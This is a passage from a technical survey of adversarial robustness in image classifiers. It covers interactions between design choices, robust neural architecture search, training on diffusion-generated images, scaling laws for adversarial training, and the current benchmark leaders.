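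Randomness in the network's predictions can also distort the count of successful attacks. If a perturbed image fools the network in 30% of runs, a single test has a 70% chance of counting it as correctly classified. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore average gradients over many runs and report how many attempts the attacker gets.

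This problem has undermined published defences. Vivek and Babu cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who broke seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference by getting around gradients that were misleading or hard to use. One of the nine, stochastic activation pruning, randomly removes activations at test time, much as dropout does. Vivek and Babu's method avoids the problem because it uses dropout only in training. On CIFAR-10, its dropout rate is already zero for the second half of training, so PGD attacks the same fixed network that makes the final decision.

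## Searches that vary several design choices at once

Most of the experiments so far changed one design choice and kept the others fixed. Such an experiment can show the effect of wider layers at one kernel size and one dropout rate, but the effect may differ at other settings. Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the width experiments of Wu and colleagues, for example, a heavier penalty helped wide networks and hurt narrow ones. Measuring an interaction requires training networks with several combinations of settings.

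### Estimating an interaction

The smallest suitable experiment has two choices with two settings each. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) includes one that combines dropout with an early form of adversarial training. A network with two layers of 3,000 units had these error rates on CIFAR-10, apparently on unperturbed images:

| | No dropout | Dropout | Effect of dropout |
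|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.57% | 39.51% | −1.06 |
| Adversarial training | 38.87% | 39.00% | +0.13 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of dropout, 0.13 − (−1.06) = 1.19 points. Dropout lowered the error by about a point in ordinary training but gave no benefit when added to adversarial training. The four error rates have uncertainties of 0.18 to 0.35 points, which combine to 0.60 points for the interaction, so chance could explain it.

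Changing one choice at a time would not have tested the network with both changes. If the separate gains of 1.06 and 1.70 points had added up, that network's error would have been 37.81%, but it was 39.00%.

Changing dropout and adversarial training at once would have left only the first and last networks to compare, with errors of 40.57% and 39.00%. The improvement of 1.57 points could then come from dropout alone, adversarial training alone, or any combination of their separate effects and interaction that adds up to 1.57. Repeating the two runs would measure the total improvement more precisely but would not separate these contributions.

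Two settings each for kernel size, width and dropout make eight combinations. Training one network per combination is enough to estimate the three separate effects, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction. Changing one choice at a time takes only four networks but gives no information about the interactions.

### Joint studies of design and training settings

No published experiment appears to vary kernel size, width and dropout in combination under adversarial training. The closest studies vary other combinations of design choices or don't use adversarial training.

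*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied depth and width together on CIFAR-10. WRN-46-15 had a robust accuracy 0.96 points higher than WRN-28-20, which is shallower and wider and took about the same time to train. Both networks have about 146 or 147 million weights, so size does not explain the difference in accuracy.

The largest joint study, *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023), concerns training settings. It tested 19,208 configurations of three deep models, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. The configurations varied nine hyperparameters (settings the designer chooses), two attack budgets and two measures of how much training to spend on each test. Using different settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training reduced the error by up to 80% on clean inputs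 and up to 43% on adversarial ones. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that robustness varied in a complicated way across the settings of adversarial training, which is a reason to tune them together.

In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) tested kernel size, network width and dropout, but without adversarial training. They started from LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained it on MNIST and changed one setting at a time. The C&W attack fooled every version, so they measured how far it had to move an image in ℓ2 distance. A larger distance means a more resistant network.

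| Network | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Standard LeNet, 5×5 kernels, no dropout (average of 100 networks) | 2.28 |
| 2×2 kernels | 2.05 |
| 3×3 kernels | 2.17 |
| 6×6 kernels | 2.26 |
| 10% dropout on the input | 2.37 |
| 40% dropout on the input | 2.57 |
| 50% dropout on the input | 2.63 |
| Combination of the best settings | 2.58 |

The average distance had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the 100 standard networks. The gain from input dropout is therefore much larger than random variation, but the difference between 3×3 and 6×6 kernels is only about twice what could arise by chance between two single runs. One summary table in the paper reverses the direction of the kernel effect, but the measurements and the conclusion both favour larger kernels. Adding filters increased the distance slightly, and dropout in the fully connected layer had little effect.

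The combined network did no better than input dropout alone. This need not mean that the changes cancelled each other's gains, because the changes other than input dropout had small effects on their own. Standard LeNet already had the preferred activation function, pooling size and stride, so those other changes were only to the kernels (from 5×5 to 6×6), the dropout in the fully connected layer and the starting weights. Burkard and Lagesse left combinations of settings, and their effect on adversarial training, for later research.

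### How architecture search works

Architecture search automates the choice of design. Researchers first define a set of allowed networks, often by specifying a cell, a small network that is repeated many times to form the full one. The nodes of a cell hold feature maps, and the edges between them represent operations. The search program chooses the operation for each edge from a list.

A common set of options includes 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions of different types, pooling, an identity connection that passes its input on unchanged, and no connection. The program can then choose kernel sizes, but the number of channels usually follows a fixed plan, and dropout is not one of the options.

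The program also needs an objective, such as accuracy under attack, and a low-compute way to estimate it, because adversarially training every candidate to completion usually takes too much compute. One method trains a single "supernet" that contains every allowed operation. Each candidate is a part of the supernet and inherits its weights, so the program can test it with little or no further training. Other searches shorten the training, use a weaker attack or measure a property that tends to accompany robustness. Mendes and colleagues found that results from low-compute adversarial training correlated highly with results from methods that use more compute, which supports the first two shortcuts.

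### RobNet

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, used adversarial training throughout their search for RobNet. Two nodes could be linked only by a 3×3 separable convolution (a depthwise convolution followed by a 1×1 layer) or an identity connection, or left unconnected. The search varied which nodes to connect and how, but not kernel size, width or dropout.

Guo and colleagues trained the supernet on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD, switching off a random selection of operations for each batch. They then drew 1,000 candidates at random, trained each for three more epochs and tested it with PGD. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, but many candidates scored far lower.

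A linear classifier trained to separate the top 300 candidates from the bottom 300 was right for 98.7% of these 600 networks. Almost all of its weights were positive, which means that adding nearly any operation made a network more likely to be in the top group, so densely connected cells were more robust. Extra capacity can't be the whole explanation, because half of the possible operations were identity connections, which add no parameters.

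When the number of convolutions was limited, placing more of them on edges between consecutive nodes also helped. Convolutions placed this way run one after another, so the benefit may come partly from depth. Guo and colleagues saw no clear effect in cells with 11 or more convolutions.

They did not retrain the 1,000 candidates from scratch, so these findings depend on shared weights and three epochs of further training. They did train the final RobNets separately. RobNet-large had 6.9 million weights and an accuracy of 49.24% under 100-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for WRN-28-10. To make RobNet-large-v2, they added channels and cells until it had 33.4 million weights. This raised natural accuracy by 7.1 points but robust accuracy by only 1.0. Because width and depth changed together, their separate effects are unknown.

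### AdvRush, RACL and a comparison at equal size

AdvRush, by Mok and colleagues, uses a penalty during the search to favour cells whose loss changes smoothly with the input. According to Wang and colleagues, the method is based on the finding that this smoothness reflects a network's robustness regardless of how the network is trained. RACL, introduced in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020), is instead designed to keep the network's Lipschitz constant low.

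AdvRush and RACL are cell-based searches, which can choose kernel sizes from a set of options but don't tune width or dropout. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) names RobNet, but not AdvRush or RACL, as a search that relied on adversarial training.

Shihua Huang and colleagues compared the three searched designs with WRN-28-10. They resized AdvRush and RACL by changing the number of cells and the initial number of channels, so the width of these versions came from the comparison and not from the search. They trained all four networks with TRADES at λ = 6 and averaged three runs. Each network needed about 5 billion multiplications per image:

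| Network | Weights | C&W, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 53.15% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 48.94% | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 53.27% | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 53.22% | 51.37% | 25.65% |

Only AdvRush clearly beat WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, by 1.24 points. Its lead was 0.12 points under C&W and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The other three networks' CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 1.5 to 1.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under C&W, but AdvRush's was only 0.37 points lower. AdvRush may resist AutoAttack unusually well, but its advantage is less certain than the 1.24-point lead suggests. Shihua Huang and colleagues' own RobustResNet-A1 beat all four networks.

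RobNet did much worse than in its original paper. Guo and colleagues had found RobNet-large-v2 3.4 points ahead of WRN-28-10 under 20-step PGD. Shihua Huang and colleagues found it 3.1 points behind under an attack with the same number of steps, so a stronger test doesn't explain the reversal. The two groups trained the networks differently, however. Guo and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 47.10%, which made it about as robust as the one Rice and colleagues had kept training long after its robustness peaked. The benefit of an architecture can evidently depend on the training method.

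### A search space tested in full

If the set of allowed networks is small enough, researchers can train all of them. Yongtao Wu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) for cells with six edges and five possible operations on each: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, an identity connection or no connection. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. They trained each distinct cell three times on each of three datasets with seven-step PGD, and called the results NAS-RobBench-201. Kernel size could be 1×1 or 3×3, but width and dropout stayed fixed.

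*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) had already tested the same 6,466 networks after ordinary training. Comparing the two sets of results shows how well a search without adversarial training can predict robustness with it. The table gives rank correlations on CIFAR-10, where 1 means that two measures put the networks in exactly the same order:

| Measured after ordinary training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
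|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.382 |

The strongest attack, PGD at 8/255, was the worst predictor of robustness, probably because it reduces nearly all ordinarily trained networks to near-zero accuracy, so they differ too little to rank well. FGSM predicted robustness well, but natural accuracy, which requires no attack, predicted it slightly better. These correlations include many poor networks that any measure would rank low. Among the best networks, the rankings by natural and robust accuracy agreed less closely.

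Yongtao Wu and colleagues also used the results to test search programs. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 48.2% under PGD. With 150 candidates to look up, a program that improved its best design step by step reached an average of 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy and 47.8% when guided by natural accuracy. Choosing candidates at random gave about 47%, so the step-by-step search improved on random choice by only about one percentage point in this space.

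### NERO-Net

Valentim and colleagues deliberately left adversarial training out of their search. They wanted to find designs that resist attacks without it, and argued that adversarial training hides how much the architecture contributes.

NERO-Net evolves complete networks instead of repeating one cell. In each generation, it makes four altered copies of the best network so far, trains them normally for 10 to 30 minutes and scores them. Valentim and colleagues ran it five times for 100 generations on CIFAR-10, starting from NSGA-Net, a network designed by an earlier evolutionary search. The program could vary depth, connections, activation functions and width, from 16 to 256 filters in each block. Convolution kernels stayed at 1×1 or 3×3 depending on the type of layer, and the networks had no dropout.

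Once the networks were accurate enough on clean images, the score became

score = 17 × C × A / (C + 16 × A)

C is natural accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that FGSM fails to change. The best network had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, for a score of 0.798. Raising A by ten points would have increased the score by 0.027, compared with 0.077 for the same increase in C, so the score still depended more on natural accuracy. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because a stronger attack would have brought almost every candidate to zero.

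The winner had 20 convolutional and transition blocks, four fully connected layers before the output layer, and 26.7 million weights, compared with 3.4 million for NSGA-Net. They retrained both networks ten times in each of two ways. The robustness figures below, like A, count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
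| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary, 20-step PGD | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial, 20-step PGD | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

Evolution improved the measure it selected for, but after adversarial training NERO-Net was less robust than the network it had evolved from. Its accuracy under AutoAttack over the whole test set was 33.96%, about six points lower. FGSM accuracy predicts robustness well across a varied set of networks, but a search that selects for it can also find networks that resist only single-step attacks. The near-zero accuracy under PGD suggests that this search did.

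Valentim and colleagues offer another explanation, that the larger network needed more training or different settings. However, against AutoAttack's two gradient-based attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained NERO-Net held up on 70.98% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net. The search evidently changed which attacks the network resists best, so NERO-Net is less robust only against the ℓ∞ attacks used in the search and in adversarial training.

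### What a winning design reveals about causes

NERO-Net differs from NSGA-Net in width, depth, connections, activation functions and final layers. Because these all differ at once, we can't tell from the scores which of them helped or hurt, just as we can't separate the effects of dropout and adversarial training by comparing the first and last cells of the two-by-two table.

Keeping the results for the losing candidates helps. Guo and colleagues could link robustness to dense connections because they compared hundreds of networks. A complete set of results, like NAS-RobBench-201, is even more useful. For any one edge, it has 3,125 pairs of cells, if duplicates are counted, that differ only in whether that edge has a 1×1 or a 3×3 convolution. Comparing the average effect of this difference under different operations on a second edge would measure the interaction between the two edges.

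The published analysis instead lists the operations in the ten most robust cells. Most edges had a 3×3 convolution, and one usually had an identity connection. This suggests that 3×3 kernels are better than 1×1 kernels, but a 3×3 layer also has nine times as many weights. Shihua Huang and colleagues found a clearer interaction when they split a convolution into parallel parts. This made networks more robust if their blocks had 1×1 layers before and after the 3×3 layer, but less robust if they used the ordinary WideResNet block.

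Testing every combination of two kernel sizes, two widths and two dropout settings would take little compute on small networks. NAS-RobBench-201 used 107,000 GPU hours for about 58,000 training runs, or 1.8 hours per run. At that rate, training each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 runs and about 44 GPU hours. The total would be somewhat higher because some versions would have wider layers or larger kernels. If robust accuracy varied by 0.3 points between runs, as it did for WRN-28-10 in the comparison above, the uncertainty in each pairwise interaction would be about a quarter of a point.

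## Model size when training data is plentiful

The best network design may also depend on how many images the network trains on. The CIFAR-10 networks described so far mostly trained on the dataset's own 50,000 images, sometimes with 500,000 extra ones. Since 2021, researchers have used image generators to make many millions more. These images have considerably raised the best robust accuracies and changed how much a larger network helps.

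### Making and mixing in generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Researchers usually measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the older diffusion model DDPM, with an FID of 3.17, by a newer one called EDM, with an FID of 1.97. On CIFAR-10 their method works as follows:

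1. Take an EDM model trained only on the dataset's own images and labels.
2. Generate an image of a chosen class and use that class as its label. Earlier groups had generated images without choosing a class, so they had to label them afterwards.
3. For a set of 1 million images, generate 5 million, score them with an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 and keep the best fifth of each class. For larger sets, keep everything.
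4. Fill each batch with 30% real and 70% generated images, or 20% and 80% if the set has more than 1 million.
5. Train with TRADES, here with a penalty weight λ of 5.

An epoch is still 50,000 images, so it takes no longer than before. The paper's longest run on a large network had 50 million generated images and lasted 2,000 epochs. Training used each real image about 400 times but each generated image 1.6 times on average.

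The generator's own training data matters too. On TinyImageNet, 1 million images from an EDM trained on that dataset alone raised a WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.56% to 23.40%. With images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy reached 31.30%. Some of this larger gain therefore probably comes from the additional real photographs used to train the generator.

Diffusion models can also help without generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model and reports consistent gains across datasets.

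### Less robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues report that EDM images eliminated the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found on fixed datasets, and their results for longer training agree. With 1 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack after 400 epochs and 63.96% after 800 epochs with larger batches. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, it reached 67.31%. That schedule is twelve times as long as the one on which Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 lost 8.2 points.

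This is probably because a network can't memorise an image it sees only once or twice. Enough real images have a similar effect, as Hanxun Huang and colleagues found with 500,000 extra images.

### How much a larger network gains

WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights, about seven times as many as WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for both networks, from their own work and from two earlier papers that used DDPM:

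| Generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, DDPM | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| 100 million, DDPM | 63.38% | 66.11% | 2.73 |
| 1 million, EDM | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| 50 million, EDM | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.52 |

Model size seems to matter less without extra images. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists two networks trained with a method called LAS-AT, apparently on CIFAR-10 alone. WRN-70-16 has nearly six times as many weights as WRN-34-10, but its AutoAttack accuracy is only 1.35 points higher, at 57.61% compared with 56.26%.

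It is less clear whether the benefit of a larger network keeps growing after the first million generated images. The benefit shrank in the DDPM comparison and grew in the EDM one. In the last row of the table, though, the larger network also trained for more epochs with smaller batches, which gave it 2.5 times as many weight updates.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of network size, amount of data and image quality together. They trained eight WideResNets on CIFAR-10 images from generators:

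| Network | Weights | Network | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 6 million | WRN-58-12 | 122 million |
| WRN-40-4 | 9 million | WRN-82-12 | 178 million |
| WRN-82-4 | 20 million | WRN-70-16 | 267 million |
| WRN-28-12 | 53 million | WRN-82-16 | 316 million |

They made seven sets of images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. To get the worse sets, they ran EDM for fewer steps. Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images and, with rare exceptions, saw each image once. All of them used TRADES with λ = 5. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted this formula to the loss on test images:

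loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on image quality:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Lower-quality images raise E, and adding more of them cannot make up for that. They also lower B, so adding more helps less.

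For a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million of the best images, the loss of 0.73 is the sum of three terms: 0.064 that depends on model size, 0.109 that depends on the amount of data, and 0.561 that neither can reduce. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

Network size matters more when training data is plentiful, at least for small networks. This formula does not capture that, because it adds its terms together, so a larger network lowers the predicted loss by the same amount whether it trains on 5 million images or 100 million. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the fit all networks with under 100 million weights that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted such large sets. WRN-28-4, the smallest, did worse than the formula predicted. Putting these runs back barely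 changed the fitted values, which suggests that the extra effect of size is modest over this range.

### A smaller network at equal compute

A ten-step training attack takes as much computation as 21 forward passes through the network, the two predictions for the TRADES loss take 2, and the gradient for the weights takes the equivalent of 4. The total of 27 is nine times the computation of an ordinary training step. For standard WideResNets, a full training run needs about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of images the network trains on. With the same amount of computation, a network with half the weights can therefore train on twice as many images.

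Under the fitted law, extra compute should be used to increase network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at nearly the same rate when the images are good. With the worst images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, since more images of that quality add little.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its compute budget. It processed 100 million images over 2,000 epochs. WRN-82-8 has 79 million weights, so it can process about 340 million images with the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with that budget, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for WRN-70-16, which is more than three times as large.

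The better balance of size and data explains only part of this gain. If image quality is held equal, the published law predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues also used images from newer generators, and WRN-82-8 is half as wide as WRN-70-16 and has 12 more layers. Shihua Huang and colleagues had found a depth share of about 0.7 to be best. By their definition, the share is 0.62 for WRN-82-8 and 0.41 for WRN-70-16, so part of the gain may come from using a deeper, narrower network.

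A designer who wants a network that needs less compute to run can choose a model smaller than the optimum. According to the fitted law, halving the optimal size and training on more images adds only about 10% to the training compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% natural accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of WRN-82-8, and it used about seven times the compute. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, so a classifier can be trained without the real images once a generator has learned from them.

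### The predicted ceiling

Perfect images would have an FID of zero. With an infinitely large network and an infinite supply of them, the law leaves a loss of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8% accuracy, hence their predicted ceiling near 90%. With data from their best generator, the ceiling would be about 84%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

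The ceiling is a long extrapolation, since their most robust network was 16 points below it. It also depends on the form of the law. A second formula, in which image quality limits the benefit of adding more images, left a loss of 0.52 even with perfect images, which the same straight line converts to 87%. The slow approach to the ceiling is better supported than the ceiling's exact height. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

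### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Measuring robust accuracy against the original labels assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes what the picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack and asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to classify the perturbed versions.

They counted an image as valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too unclear to identify.

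If people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Without the invalid images, human accuracy rises to 96.46% and the network's rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network is therefore closer to human performance than its usual score suggests, but still 17 points below it.

The human figure of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling but is only weak evidence for it. The attack explains only part of the human error. People were about 25 points less accurate on the perturbed images than on the originals, so they also misclassified roughly a tenth of the originals, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points of error. The images were also made to fool one particular network, and attacks on another might invalidate more or fewer labels. Earlier work found that perturbations generated using robust networks fool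 people more easily than those generated using ordinary ones.

It is more certain that some labels become wrong than exactly what share do. This may also matter for training, because the weaker attack used there can make labels wrong too. In one example, ten-step PGD altered a test picture labelled "horse" so that it could pass for a dog. A network trained on pictures altered like this would have to learn labels that no longer fit.

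### What extra compute buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, approached scaling through compute alone. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 and varying the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether they added 1 million generated images. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

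robust accuracy = C × compute^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute improves results less in adversarial training than in standard training. They rely on other researchers' results for standard training because they trained no such networks themselves. They also had trouble reproducing published results. Their version of a WRN-70-16 recipe reached 59.92%, while they give the original result as 63.58%, so their curve may be too low.

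Both scaling studies found that increasing compute alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues' step from WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015, also very small. Both studies also found that generated data helps. In Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments, adding it reduced the large differences between losses and between runs with and without weight averaging, while network size came to matter more. The studies are not fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura co-authored both.

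Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million generated images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues put much of theirs into new images, and their best network was over 13 points more robust.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models and found that the success rate of attacks was much more strongly associated with model size than with the amount of training data. In a joint fit, the rate was 12.5 percentage points lower for ten times as many weights and 0.5 points lower for ten times as much data. However, the comparison was observational, the models differed in architecture, training method and data quality, and the larger ones tended to have more data. The result does not conflict with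 the two scaling studies, because these models were not adversarially trained and the attacks were colour changes, geometric masks, image damage and style changes, none of them gradient-based.

### The current leaders and the effect of width alone

As of May 2026, Croce and colleagues listed these models at the top of their tables for ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | First published |
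|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network leads on CIFAR-10, and their WRN-82-8 is third. The full leaderboard has a few more models than these tables, so a slightly better result may exist.

The ImageNet leader is a Swin-L from *MIMIR* (2023), which first trains a vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of images and then trains it adversarially. Such networks are hard to make robust without some form of pre-training, and *MIMIR* cites a robust accuracy below 30% for a ViT-B trained from scratch. The *MIMIR* Swin-L leads another Swin-L from 2023, which scored 59.56%, by only six of the 5,000 test images. A ConvNeXt-L scored 58.48%.

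The same tables contain a few pairs of networks with the same training method and depth but different widths. On CIFAR-10, apparently without extra images, doubling the width from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 added 0.71 to 0.79 points with three methods. On ImageNet, the "L" versions of Swin and ConvNeXt have as many blocks as the "B" versions but 1.5 times as many channels. In five such pairs, the wider network was 1.56 to 3.78 points more robust.

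A smaller increase in width thus brought a larger gain on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. This is consistent with width helping more when data is plentiful, but the datasets, budgets and types of network also differ, and the paired networks may have been trained differently.

A cleaner test would widen a CIFAR-10 network at a fixed depth while varying the number of generated images, but the tables have no such comparison. They do have one for depth, where going from WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16 with generated images added 0.38 points. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the networks needed to test width, including WRN-28-4 and WRN-28-12, but fitted their law to the total number of weights. The law predicts that tripling the width of WRN-28-4 would add about 4.8 points and roughly tripling its depth about 3.0, but only because tripling the width multiplies the number of weights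 by nine. It predicts the same loss for any two networks with the same number of weights, and no two of the eight networks were close enough in size to check whether shape matters.
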